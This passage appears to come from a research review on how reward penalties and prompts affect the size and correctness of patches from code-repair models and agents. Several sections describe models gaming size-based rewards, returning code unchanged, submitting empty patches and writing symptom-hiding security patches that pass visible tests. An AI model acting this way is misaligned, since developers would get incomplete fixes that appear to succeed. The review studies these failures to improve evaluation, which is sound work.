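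Li and colleagues deduct 1.5 points for a response that is not a diff, which presumably covers an empty patch. But a one-line change to a comment is a valid diff, and it would earn 0.835 in this example without fixing anything.

The last row uses the real training coefficients. An unchanged function that still builds and passes its old tests earns 0.60 with no risk. A perfect fix the same size as the developer's earns 1/1.33, or 0.75. If a failed attempt does not build and earns nothing, attempting a fix has a higher expected reward than leaving the function alone only when the model has more than about an 80% chance of writing that perfect fix. A correct fix also earns less than 0.60 when *D*<sub>m</sub> is just over twice *D*<sub>h</sub>. Because *D* multiplies characters by lines, this happens when the edit is about 42% larger than the developer's in both characters and lines.

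In practice, leaving the function unchanged is often a poor choice too. Other parts of the same pull request may have changed the types or functions it depends on, so the old version may no longer compile. When the trained model returned code unchanged in the evaluation, that code built in only 19% to 37% of cases, depending on which model had written it. At those rates, an unchanged function would earn roughly 0.11 to 0.22 on average, so doing nothing is much less attractive than the table suggests, except for functions that still build.

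### When every repair in the group passes

A small penalty can have a large effect once GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Ke and colleagues do use this division, according to both their stated objective and their list of training settings. If all the repairs in a group pass and the penalty is on, each reward is 1 − *βP*<sub>i</sub>. The mean is 1 − *β* mean(*P*) and the standard deviation is *β* std(*P*), so the advantage is

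*A*<sub>i</sub> = −(*P*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*P*)) / std(*P*).

The weight *β* has cancelled out. Ke and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their formulas. The next table gives the advantages for a group of eight repairs, where each passing repair has one of two lengths, short or long. When all eight pass, four are short and four are long. When one fails, it is a long one, which leaves four short and three long.

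| Group | Weight *β* | Short, passing | Long, passing | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 0.05 | +1 | −1 | none |
| All pass | 0.25 | +1 | −1 | none |
| One fails | 0.05 | +0.41 | +0.34 | −2.64 |
| One fails | 0.25 | +0.54 | +0.15 | −2.60 |

When one repair in the group fails, training still makes the long repairs more likely, almost as much as it does the short ones. When none fail, training makes the long repairs less likely, at full strength, although their reward of 0.963 is only 0.023 below that of the short repairs. In a group where every repair passes, only the penalty makes the rewards differ, so the model learns only about size. Without the penalty, the rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from that group.

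The size of the difference in length cancels as well, because *P*<sub>i</sub> depends on how many standard deviations a repair is from the group's average. Patches of 3 and 4 lines get the same advantages as patches of 3 and 80. The pressure to shrink patches therefore does not ease as the model approaches the smallest sufficient edit, and stops only when all the passing repairs are the same size or when shrinking them causes failures.

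A failed repair in the example gets an advantage of about −2.6, so training quickly discourages the model from cutting lines that the tests need. Nothing comparable protects code that the tests do not exercise, such as handling for rare inputs.

Zhu and colleagues describe subtracting the group's mean but do not mention dividing by the standard deviation. With subtraction alone, two passing repairs that differ by 0.01 in excess also differ by 0.01 in advantage, so the pressure to shrink patches fades as they become similar. When a reward includes a size term, whether to divide by the standard deviation may matter more than the penalty's nominal weight.

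### Smaller patches with the same or better pass rates

Despite these incentives, moderate penalties mostly worked. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 damaged programs with 16 repairs per program. They tested it on 20 types of fault absent from training, such as swapping `min` for `max` or `append` for `extend`. The ablation below changes only the reward.

| Reward | Pass rate | Excess distance | Added cognitive complexity |
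|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

Adding the size penalty to the correctness reward cut excess editing by almost three quarters, and the pass rate rose by 4.7 percentage points. The reward in the "edit size only" row presumably still gives failed repairs a low score, because a reward for small edits alone would be highest when the model returned the broken program unchanged. Adding cognitive complexity to the reward made the repairs more complex than training on correctness alone did. Zhu and colleagues suspect that cognitive complexity is too coarse a measure for small bugs.

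The trained model also kept its general coding ability. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems unrelated to the training task, went from 32.6% to 33.2%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates minimal repairs instead of exploring its own, lowered that score to 17.7%, and the resulting model passed only 45.8% of the unfamiliar repair tasks. It had apparently learned to reverse the specific faults in the training set. Reinforcement learning taught a more general preference for small edits, and training only a small set of added weights produced most of that preference.

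The smaller edits carried over to real bugs in another language. Zhu and colleagues tested on the single-method bugs in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects. The 4B model's average repair shrank from 51.9 changed tokens to 35.3, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. For a 14B model, the average repair shrank from 40.3 tokens to 34.5 and the pass rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%. These 0.4-point drops are probably too small to be meaningful. But both models solve so few of these bugs that the results provide little evidence about the harder ones, where a full fix may need more code.

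Ke and colleagues found similar gains. They measured how often a single attempt both passed and was no larger than the reference patch. For a 7B model on Verilog, this rate was 36.7% before training, 8.5% after training for correctness and 68.1% after training with the size penalty. The two trained models had almost the same ordinary pass rate, 68.4% without the penalty and 68.7% with it, so nearly all the large repairs in Verilog were avoidable, at least for planted bugs. The penalised model copies most of its input, so a decoding method that predicts upcoming tokens from the prompt ran about 15% faster with it than with the untrained model.

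One of their examples suggests why small edits can improve correctness. A Python function should round a number given as text to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The buggy version handles trailing zeros and empty strings properly but has two rounding calls swapped. The model trained for correctness rewrote the function, lost the empty-string handling and rounded negative halves towards zero. The model trained with the size penalty only swapped the two calls back, so it kept the existing handling of special cases.

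Zhong and colleagues used changes from real Rust pull requests. They had noticed that models tend to edit another model's code more heavily than their own, so they trained Olmo3 7B on 355 changes to functions written by a larger Qwen model. They evaluated it on functions by five different models. Edit sizes are scaled so that 0 is the smallest edit and 1 the largest that any of seven models made on the same task. Arrows show the change from the untrained to the trained model.

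| Author of the function | Edit size, all tasks | Edit size where both versions passed | Tasks passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.31 → 0.22 | 16.9% → 19.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.22 | 16.2% → 18.4% |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.51 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.14 | 20.0% → 25.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.34 → 0.25 | 12.4% → 20.9% |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.47 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.02 | 24.1% → 20.3% |

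Edits shrank by half or more on this scale, and pass rates rose for every author except Olmo3 7B itself. In that case, the pass rates differed by three tasks out of 79, and the comparison limited to tasks that both versions passed included at most ten. Asking the untrained model for minimal edits did not reliably shrink edits or raise pass rates.

The "halving" is weaker evidence of tidier fixes than it seems. On tasks that both the trained and untrained versions solved, the average edit fell from 93 characters to 74 for Qwen's functions and from 157 to 106 for GPT-OSS's, but rose slightly from 94 to 96 for Olmo3.1's. Much of the overall reduction therefore comes from tasks where at least one version failed. Some of that reduction is certainly useful, since a sprawling edit that does not compile is no help. In one such case, a function needed a single new branch for a processor type. The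 untrained model also added a type definition with invalid syntax, while the trained model added only the branch.

Li and colleagues report the largest gain on full repositories, with their model's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rising from 17.8% to 40.7%. They kept the size penalty in the score throughout and varied other parts of the method, such as the reward model's input and how the reward is divided among edited lines. Their results show that a model trained with a capped size penalty can improve substantially on realistic tasks, but not whether the penalty contributed to the improvement. Because the results are resolve rates rather than patch sizes, they also don't show whether the penalty made patches smaller.

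### What a heavier penalty costs

Ke and colleagues varied the threshold and weight for their 7B model on HumanEvalFix, a set of 164 Python functions with planted logical errors. Before this training the model passed 86.28% on a single attempt.

| Threshold *α* | Weight *β* | Passed | Passed and no larger than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | none | 89.82% | 47.44% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 90.73% | 81.74% |
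| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.19% | 81.62% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.78% | 77.93% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.06% | 80.27% |

A light penalty did not measurably lower the pass rate. The gain from 89.82% to 91.19% is only about two tasks, so it is weak evidence that the penalty improves correctness. With a weight of 0.25, the pass rate was slightly lower than with no penalty. A threshold of 0.5 with a weight of 0.2 lowered it by almost five points, about eight tasks, and left the model slightly worse at fixing bugs than before training.

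Ke and colleagues say the threshold is meant to keep the model from neglecting correctness. At a low penalty weight, their table gives little support for this, because removing the threshold lowered the pass rate by less than half a point. The row with the lowest pass rate changes both the threshold and the weight, so it does not show which change caused the drop.

The heavier weight did not make successful repairs smaller. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of passing repairs that were no larger than the reference was 90% with a weight of 0.05 and 88% with a weight of 0.25. The cancellation described above would help explain this. At that threshold the penalty applies only when seven or eight repairs pass, and when all eight pass, the weight makes no difference. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 extends the penalty to groups with up to four failures, where the weight does matter. The share then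 rose to 94%, alongside the loss in correctness.

The size penalty also hurt the smaller, 3B model when it got several attempts at the same Python bug. With one attempt, the versions trained with and without the penalty solved similar shares of bugs, 79.1% and 80.5%. With ten attempts, the version without the penalty solved 88.4% and the penalised version only 81.1%, less than the untrained model's 86.5%. The penalised model seems to try much the same repair each time. The 7B model did not have this problem, so the effect may depend on model size or on the settings, but it would matter to anyone who samples several patches and keeps one that passes.

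### Under-editing and benchmarks with tiny fixes

Zhong and colleagues report the clearest sign of under-editing in these four studies. Their trained model returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of cases. All of these responses were certain to fail, because the researchers had removed every task where the original function already passed all the new tests.

Zhong and colleagues attribute them to the similarity reward, which makes the model more willing to leave code alone when it does not know how to complete the request. They give no matching figure for the untrained model, so the size of the increase is unknown. Leaving the code alone probably lost little, since the untrained model's edits on these tasks passed only 6% to 17% of the tests on average.

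More worryingly, individual cases showed that the trained model often failed to carry out renames that the untrained model handled. In one task, a type called `LexError` had been renamed `Reject`, and the function needed the new name in a few places. The untrained model made the substitutions, but the trained model kept the old name and made an unrelated edit that broke a character literal. The required change was small and easy, so difficulty does not explain the omission.

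Li and colleagues also describe an incomplete repair of a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Their model changed the file that draws colour bars but not a second file that had to pass on a new parameter. They attribute the omission to the model's failure to find the second location. A penalty on edit size would also favour the shorter patch, and the example does not show which explanation is correct.

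Zhu and colleagues and Ke and colleagues could hardly have found this problem in their experiments, because the correct fixes in their benchmarks are tiny. A model that had learned never to change more than two lines could score 100% on the 400 damaged Python functions, even though it could not make a fix that needs ten. The benchmark cannot distinguish that model from one that changes exactly what each task requires.

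On such tasks, rewarding smaller patches also helps the model find the correct one. Zhu and colleagues give this as the main reason their edit-only reward still produced a high pass rate, because a correct solution in their data is one with minimal edits. A preference for one-token changes would help less with a missing feature, or with a bug whose fix requires changes to several callers.

Averaging excess distance over passing repairs only, as researchers usually do, can hide the problem further. The supervised model that passed just 45.8% of unfamiliar tasks had the best average excess in the comparison, −0.008, but that average excluded its failures.

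Detecting under-editing requires tasks whose reference patches range from one line to many, with pass rates reported separately for each size. If a size penalty makes a model leave out needed work, the model's pass rate should fall on tasks with large reference patches, even if its overall average rises. Zhong and colleagues collected Rust changes that would allow this comparison, but they report pass rates by the author of the code, not by the size of the developer's change.

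## Instructions to make the smallest change

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still ask it to change less code. Three studies each tested their models both with and without such a request, on single functions or similarly short pieces of code. The request clearly helped in one study, had mixed effects in another and made almost no overall difference in the third. The studies used different wording, models and programming languages, and any of these could explain why the results differ.

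### Asking the model to keep the original code

Zhu and colleagues ran the largest test. They gave each model a task description and a damaged function. One version of the prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function." The other version differed only by adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Both told the model not to change the function's signature, default arguments or documentation.

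The researchers compared the two prompts in 50 settings, each a model with or without extended reasoning. The average excess over the known fix fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with a decrease in all 50 settings. The average pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7% (95% confidence interval for the gain 1.5 to 3.1 points), with improvements in 40 settings. Five open-weight models, tested separately, gained about four points. The effect also held for three models that made eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, so it is unlikely to be due to sampling each answer only once.

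Individual models responded very differently:

| Model | Excess distance | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.394 → 0.226 | 72.3% → 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 0.299 → 0.159 | 82.3% → 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 0.070 → 0.056 | 91.8% → 93.2% |
| Qwen3 235B (2507), no reasoning | 0.304 → 0.296 | 71.5% → 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.232 → 0.171 | 82.0% → 78.2% |

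The choice of model mattered more than the added instruction. Even when asked to keep the original code, GPT-5.4 without reasoning had an average excess of 0.285, about four times that of Claude Opus 4.7 without the instruction.

To explain why asking a model to preserve code produces more working repairs, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model starts to treat the existing function as evidence of what the developer wanted, rather than as a draft to improve. The model may also make fewer mistakes simply because it rewrites fewer lines.

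The instruction "Keep as much of the original code as possible" also gives the model a useful hint that most of the function is right. The hint is true of every task in this benchmark, but the plain prompt does not include it. If a developer adds the same words to a request that needs a large change, the hint is false. The benchmark has no such tasks, so the gain in pass rate may not carry over to them.

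### Preserving code or limiting a count

Zhu and colleagues also tried other wordings on one model, Qwen3-14B. They asked for the smallest possible patch, set a budget of three changed lines, or told the model to locate the bug before fixing it.

| Request | Pass rate | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the function | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
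| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |

The wording of the request had a large effect on diff size but little effect on correctness. The highest and lowest pass rates differ by nine tasks out of 400, too few to rank the requests. Excess distance was two thirds lower with the three-line budget than with the request to keep the original code.

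The test could hardly have shown a numerical limit doing harm, because none of the known fixes touches more than two lines and the budget allows three. If a fix needed forty lines, the model would have to exceed the budget or leave work out. A request to preserve the original code does not force that choice, because a model can add forty necessary lines and still keep everything that was there.

The request to locate the bug first, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, sets no limit on patch size, yet it reduced the excess more than the request to keep the original code did. Some over-editing may therefore happen because the model starts writing before it has found the fault. If so, asking for a diagnosis would shrink patches without giving the model a number to minimise. The evidence for this is weak, though, because it comes from one 14B model on tiny faults.

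### A less familiar language

Ke and colleagues ended the prompt with a different sentence, "Please make sure to make minimal changes to the buggy code." They tested it on four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both several generations old. The models repaired Python functions and Verilog hardware descriptions. The table shows results for a single attempt, without and with the sentence.

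| Model | Language | Passed | Passed and no larger than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Python | 84.5% → 86.9% | 52.2% → 62.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Python | 90.7% → 92.2% | 44.9% → 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Python | 86.3% → 87.2% | 60.7% → 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Python | 53.8% → 50.9% | 33.7% → 32.1% |
| GPT-4 | Verilog | 69.5% → 56.0% | 2.3% → 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verilog | 56.7% → 68.0% | 19.1% → 42.3% |
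| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Verilog | 57.4% → 57.1% | 36.7% → 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Verilog | 45.9% → 44.5% | 34.1% → 34.2% |

In Python, the three stronger models made smaller repairs and had slightly higher pass rates, much like the models in Zhu and colleagues' test. The smallest model did a little worse on both measures.

On Verilog, the same request made GPT-4 less likely to produce a working repair. Without the request, nearly all of its working repairs were larger than the reference patch. With it, these larger working repairs fell from 67.2% of attempts to 33.9%, but working repairs no larger than the reference rose by only 19.8 points, so the failure rate rose by about 13.5 points.

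A plausible explanation is that GPT-4 had been fixing Verilog code by rewriting it from its description, which does not require finding the bug. Asking for minimal changes discourages that method, so the model has to find the bug in a language it has presumably seen much less of than Python. With ten attempts per bug, GPT-4 could still fix 84.4% with the request, compared with 89.5% without it, a much narrower gap than on a single attempt.

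But an unfamiliar language cannot be the whole explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash started with a lower Verilog pass rate than GPT-4 and gained more than 11 points from the same sentence, while the two Qwen models barely changed. Perhaps Gemini could find the faults but kept introducing new ones when it rewrote the code. This is a guess, because Ke and colleagues' results do not separate failures to find a bug from failures caused by rewriting.

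### A list of things to leave alone

A longer, more specific instruction did not work better. Zhong and colleagues gave Olmo3 7B, the small model they later trained, strict guidelines in its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a request). The model was to change only what the edit required and, where possible, to leave alone things such as control flow, type and variable names, and error-handling style.

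Across 1,881 Rust editing tasks on code by five different authors, the model passed all the tests on 304 without the guidelines and 307 with them. Average edit size stayed at about 0.51, on a scale from 0 for the smallest edit any model made to 1 for the largest. But the effect on the pass rate varied widely with who wrote the code. On functions written by Haiku 4.5, the pass rate rose from 12.4% to 19.3% and the edits got larger. On functions written by Qwen3.5 35B, it fell from 16.9% to 12.3% and the edits hardly changed in size. Even on the Qwen tasks that the model solved under both prompts, its edits were longer with the guidelines, averaging 82 characters compared with 72 without them.

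Zhong and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering cannot consistently reduce excessive editing. That is fair for Olmo3 7B and this set of guidelines, but too broad for models in general, because a much shorter request reduced the average edit size in all 50 of Zhu and colleagues' settings.

Two differences may explain the contrast. Olmo3 7B solved fewer than one task in five, and a model that often cannot write a correct edit may also be bad at judging which changes an edit requires. The tasks also differ. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, a correct fix keeps almost all of the original code. In the Rust tasks, the rest of the pull request has already changed and the function has to change with it, sometimes including names and types that the model is supposed to leave alone under the guidelines.

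### Whole repositories

Evidence about prompts for repository-level repair is less direct. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) collected the patches of 28 repair systems from the November 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They read each system's papers, reports and code to see whether it instructs the model to limit its changes. They then compared the size of successful patches with that of the developers' own, measured as lines added plus lines deleted.

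| Instruction to limit changes | Lines changed, relative to the developer's patch |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 209% more |
| Implicit | 50% more |
| None | 191% more |

Systems explicitly told to make the smallest change wrote patches about as large as systems given no such instruction. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that patch size depends far more on how a system produces its repairs than on the prompt.

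However, this comparison is between different systems, not between the same system with and without the instruction. The systems also differ in their models, their tools and how often they revise a patch. Those that revise repeatedly changed 406% more lines than developers did, while those that don't changed 96% more. A team may also add an explicit instruction because its agent over-edits, so the patches could still be large even if the instruction is working. The small patches in the "implicit" group suggest that something other than wording is involved, since there is no obvious reason for a hint to work so much better than a direct request. Luo and colleagues describe these results as associations rather than causes.

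The line counts also include tests and scripts for reproducing the bug. The four systems with the largest patches also left such files in most often. An agent could keep its fix small, as instructed, and still submit a long patch full of tests.

An instruction to make the smallest change can be expected to have less effect in a repository than on a single function. A model repairing one function sees the instruction next to the code and answers once. An agent may take dozens of steps, reading files and test output unrelated to the instruction, and it may add more code after each failed attempt. The larger patches from systems that revise repeatedly are consistent with this explanation, but confirming it would require testing the same agent with and without the instruction.

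### Asking for a smaller patch afterwards

Luo and colleagues also measured what happens when a model shortens a finished patch, this time comparing the same patches before and after. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the bug report, the relevant code and the patch from one of four systems, and asked it for a more concise version. The table gives the number of SWE-bench Verified tasks resolved, out of 500.

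| System that wrote the patch | Lines changed, relative to the developer's patch | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 18% more → 1% more | 254 → 215 |
| SWE-agent | 691% more → 42% more | 333 → 303 |
| Moatless | 133% more → 22% more | 354 → 310 |
| OpenHands | 127% more → 8% more | 359 → 330 |

The patches became much smaller, but each system resolved 29 to 44 fewer tasks, a drop of 8% to 15%. Agentless had the largest percentage drop, although its patches were already close in size to the developers' and had the least to cut. When a patch has little excess, a system asked to shorten it is more likely to remove necessary code.

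Some of the loss may come from rewriting working code, which can break it even when the goal isn't to shorten it. Luo and colleagues did not test a rewrite without the request to shorten. Their own refiner, a smaller model trained for this job, brought patches close to the size of the developers' patches, with net results ranging from 4 tasks lost to 24 gained. Patches can therefore be shortened without breaking them, but a prompt alone did not keep the model from cutting too much.

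Goel and colleagues asked agents to audit their finished diffs for unneeded code, then checked the answers by reverting blocks and rerunning the tests. The agents found 35.5% of the unneeded code. Of the code they marked as unneeded, 65.7% was, so about a third of their proposed deletions would have removed something the tests require.

Goel and colleagues compared agents' review of their own work with mechanical pruning, which removes any block of code if the tests available to the agent still pass without it. Pruning removed 67.3% of the unneeded code, but only 46.3% of what it removed was unneeded, and 11% of the pruned patches no longer resolved their task. Agents that review their own work seem to be more careful, but they miss most of the unneeded code.

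A safer procedure is to rerun the tests after shortening the patch and restore the original if any fail. Luo and colleagues' refiner has a mode that does this, and it lost no resolved tasks in that mode. That result follows from the design, because the refiner ran the benchmark's own tests. A developer has to rely on the project's existing tests, which may still pass after a needed line is removed.

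### How an instruction differs from a reward

A size penalty and a minimal-diff instruction can both aim for small diffs, but they affect a model differently. Training with a penalty reinforces any habit that lowers the line count, including unintended ones. An instruction changes only the model's input. The model is not scored on its line count and carries nothing over to the next task, so the instruction alone does not train it to exploit the count.

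But nothing enforces an instruction. A model can almost completely ignore it, as Qwen3 235B did. A model can also follow it when the only repair it could manage was a larger change, as GPT-4 may have done in Verilog. Instructions also do less than training where training works well. On Verilog, Ke and colleagues' instruction raised the share of the 7B model's repairs that passed and stayed within the reference size by 1.3 points, while their size penalty nearly doubled that share.

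An instruction can, however, include exceptions. "Leave unrelated code alone, but update every caller" specifies which changes the developer wants, which a count of changed lines cannot do. A capable model can weigh such an instruction against the rest of the request. Zhu and colleagues' request to keep the original code is somewhat similar, since it names what to protect and sets no numeric target, although other wordings did better in their Qwen3-14B test.

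Diff size can still be optimised in other ways, though none of these studies tested them. An agent with a command line can measure its own diff and keep revising until it fits a stated budget. A developer who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the smallest diffs is also optimising diff size, even though the model is not. Given Zhu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B, that developer would choose the three-line budget, which had the smallest edits, over the request to locate the bug first, which had the highest pass rate. The model passed only eight fewer of the 400 tasks with the three-line budget, but every fix in that benchmark fits within the budget.

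## Needed fixes left out

Under-editing means leaving out changes that the task requires. An agent can submit no patch, repair only one of several faulty places, or hide a fault's symptom without fixing the fault. These usually make a smaller diff than the full fix, so pressure to keep diffs small favours them whenever they pass the tests. Few experiments have tested for omissions in agents trained or told to edit less. Most of the evidence comes from related settings, where an incomplete patch was acceptable because the tests were weak or the agent was allowed to do nothing.

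### One bug in three places

Suppose a shop's software has a function `parse_date(text, day_first=False)`. It reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March unless the caller sets `day_first=True`. American suppliers depend on that default, so changing it would make the software misread their dates. Three import routines, for orders, invoices and refunds, handle European dates but call the function without the option, and each is in its own file.

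A customer reports that importing an order dated 25/04/2026 crashes the program, because there is no month 25. A developer writes a test that imports this order and checks only that the program doesn't crash.

| Patch | Lines changed | Test | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | Fails | All three imports crash or misread dates |
| Set the option for orders | 1 | Passes | Invoices and refunds |
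| Skip orders whose date starts with a number above 12 | 2 | Passes | Some orders disappear, and all three imports still misread 03/04 |
| Set the option for all three | 3 | Passes | Nothing |

The smallest patch that passes the tests repairs the order import and leaves the other two imports broken. The full fix is no more likely to pass, so any penalty on diff size, however small, favours the incomplete patch.

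A stricter test that checks the order's stored date would catch the patch that skips orders, but not the one-line repair. Only tests of the invoice and refund imports can distinguish that repair from the full fix. Without those tests, the omission could go unnoticed for months, because an invoice dated 03/04/2026 gets a valid but wrong date and causes no error.

### Bugs that someone has already fixed

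Bug trackers contain reports of bugs that someone has since fixed, and an agent that gets such a report should leave the code alone. ETH SRI, a research lab at ETH Zurich, tested whether agents do this on 235 tasks, 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from AGENTbench, a collection of newer and less familiar projects. Each agent received the bug report and the code as it stood after the fix. Any meaningful change to the code counted as a failure, but agents could edit tests and documentation.

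No model left the code alone significantly more than half the time. GLM-5 and the Claude models did so about 50% of the time, and most others less than 30%. The fix was in the most recent commit, so the models could have found it by checking the project's history.

GPT-5.4 mini correctly abstained in 24% of cases. That rate rose to 77% when the model was told to investigate whether the issue still existed, try to reproduce it, and fix it only if the reproduction succeeded. Telling the model to reproduce the bug before patching, without explicitly giving it the option to do nothing, raised the rate only to 30%.

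In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on a different sample, 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The starting rates were higher, but permission to abstain helped here too. GPT-5.4 mini went from 60.5% to 88.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 65.0% to 80.5%.

Permission to abstain seems to have changed what the agents did with their findings more than what they found. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label the actions in Sonnet's runs. When the prompt asked Sonnet only to reproduce and fix the bug, Sonnet recognised in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already gone, but left the code alone in only 65.5%. With permission to abstain, the figures were 81.0% and 80.5%. Longer reasoning had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 mini, the only model tested at several levels of reasoning effort.

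Giving the models permission to leave the code unchanged did not measurably reduce the share of ordinary, unfixed bugs they resolved. Sonnet resolved 72.0% with the plain bug report and 72.5% with the permission added, while GPT-5.4 mini went from 60.8% to 65.5%. The margins of error are six or seven points, so the apparent gain may be noise, but a large loss is unlikely.

### A wrong fix already in place

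Letting agents abstain looks much worse when the code already contains an incorrect fix. ETH SRI applied patches by GPT-5.4 nano that fail the benchmark's tests, then asked agents to fix the reported issue or abstain if it was resolved. Sonnet 4.6 submitted an empty patch in 70% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 94%, although every case still needed a fix.

The prompt allowed agents to abstain but included no size penalty or instruction to keep the patch small. These results show that agents often leave necessary work undone when doing nothing counts as success. They do not show that a size penalty would have the same effect, though it would also make an empty patch score higher than a failed attempt of any length.

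Gloaguen and colleagues also ran the agents on 150 tasks with wrong patches written by GPT-5 nano, both with and without permission to abstain, and this comparison changes the interpretation.

| Model and prompt | No code change | Task resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 70.7% | 8.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, may abstain | 81.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 77.3% | 5.3% |
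| GPT-5.4 mini, may abstain | 93.6% | 2.9% |

Most of the inaction happened without permission. Permission raised the rate of inaction by 11 points for Sonnet and 16 for GPT-5.4 mini, but the share of resolved tasks fell by less than three points for each model, which is within the margin of error. Few of the edits the agents gave up would have worked.

The wrong patch itself seems to have done more damage. The tasks were hard, since GPT-5 nano had failed all of them, but without GPT-5 nano's patch, Sonnet resolved 27.3% and GPT-5.4 mini 24.4%. With the patch in place and the same plain bug report, they resolved 8.7% and 5.3%.

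One possible reason is that the agents checked only the example in the bug report. Once someone had set the option for orders in the shop's software, a later agent would import the reported order, see no crash and conclude that the bug was gone. If that is what happened, an incomplete patch makes the next agent less likely to finish the fix.

An empty patch can also come from a failed edit. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) examined runs in which SWE-agent stopped without a valid diff, typically after repeated invalid edits or loops of tool calls that made no progress. When GPT-5-nano could edit a program's structure instead of its raw text, its empty patches fell from 233 to 36 and its accuracy rose by 20.8 points. Qwen3-8B's empty patches fell from 179 to 138 without a matching gain in accuracy, apparently because the model could not work out the fixes. A rise in empty patches after training with a size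 penalty therefore would not be enough to show that the penalty caused it.

### Removing whatever the visible tests allow

An agent that minimises its diff while keeping the available tests passing faces the same problem as the pruning procedure that Goel and colleagues tried on finished patches. The procedure removes blocks one after another as long as the available tests pass, but it never removes all of a patch's code. The benchmark's hidden tests then show whether the shortened patch still resolves the task.

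Goel and colleagues ran this procedure once with only the tests that the agent had written or chosen to run, and once with the project's existing tests as well. The table compares both versions with the self-audit, in which agents reviewed their own diffs. (For a few models, a close relative did the audit.)

| | Pruning, agent's tests | Pruning, agent's and project's tests | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
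| Patches | 2,495 | 2,495 | 6,345 |
| Code blocks removed | 19.7% | 17.1% | 9.0% |
| Unneeded code removed (recall) | 66.5% | 67.3% | 35.5% |
| Removals that were unneeded (precision) | 39.6% | 46.3% | 65.7% |
| Patches still resolving | 86.6% | 89.1% | 98.2% |

With both the agent's tests and the project's tests, pruning removed 863 blocks. About 460 of them were needed, either to pass the hidden tests or to reproduce what the developer's patch does. Most of these needed blocks implemented behaviour that neither set of tests exercises. The same procedure would remove the invoice and refund lines from a complete fix for the shop's software.

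Goel and colleagues also allowed the procedure to remove every code block in a patch, checking the result only against the tests the agent ran. The share of patches that still resolved their bugs then fell from 86.6% to 84.3%. For some bugs, those tests evidently pass without any code change, so the smallest patch that passes them is empty.

The self-audit broke only 1.8% of patches, partly because it removed about half as large a share of the code, but it also tended to remove required code that was untested. The models removed 14.7% of the blocks that do the same thing as the developer's patch but that the hidden tests do not need, compared with 2.6% of the blocks that those tests need.

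Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests pass is no better. Goel and colleagues rewound 3,031 successful runs to that point. The patches had only 2% fewer code blocks than the final versions, and 83 of them failed the hidden tests, so some of the work that agents do after their tests pass is necessary.

All of these patches resolved their tasks before they were shortened, so the success rate could only fall. Pruning also deletes whole blocks, whereas a trained agent could rewrite a long fix as a shorter one with the same behaviour. The 11% loss is therefore a poor prediction of how agents trained with a size penalty would perform. It is better evidence about the tests, because the agents had run their own tests and these still left a good deal of required code unprotected.

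### Hiding the symptom

Security bugs offer clear recent examples of patches that hide a symptom. *PatchBench* (2026) gave agents 213 vulnerabilities to patch, each with a proof-of-concept input that crashes the program. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks. The failure analysis focused on patches that stopped the original crash but failed on related attacks or broke the program for harmless inputs. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 87 such patches, 47 of which guarded against the symptom with an incomplete local check. OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 72, and 39 of them did the same. Other patches stopped the crash by preventing the faulty operation from running, which also removed functionality that the program needed.

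*PatchBench* attributes these patterns to validation that uses only the original proof of concept. A larger budget raised Claude Code's success rate only from 56.8% to 58.2%. The experiment did not include a size penalty, but one would probably encourage the same behaviour, because a check beside the crash often takes fewer lines than a repair where the bad data originates.

Repair systems built before language models also left out needed fixes, on a larger scale. They generated many candidate patches and kept those that passed a test suite. GenProg, the best known, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, and found that GenProg had correctly fixed only two defects.

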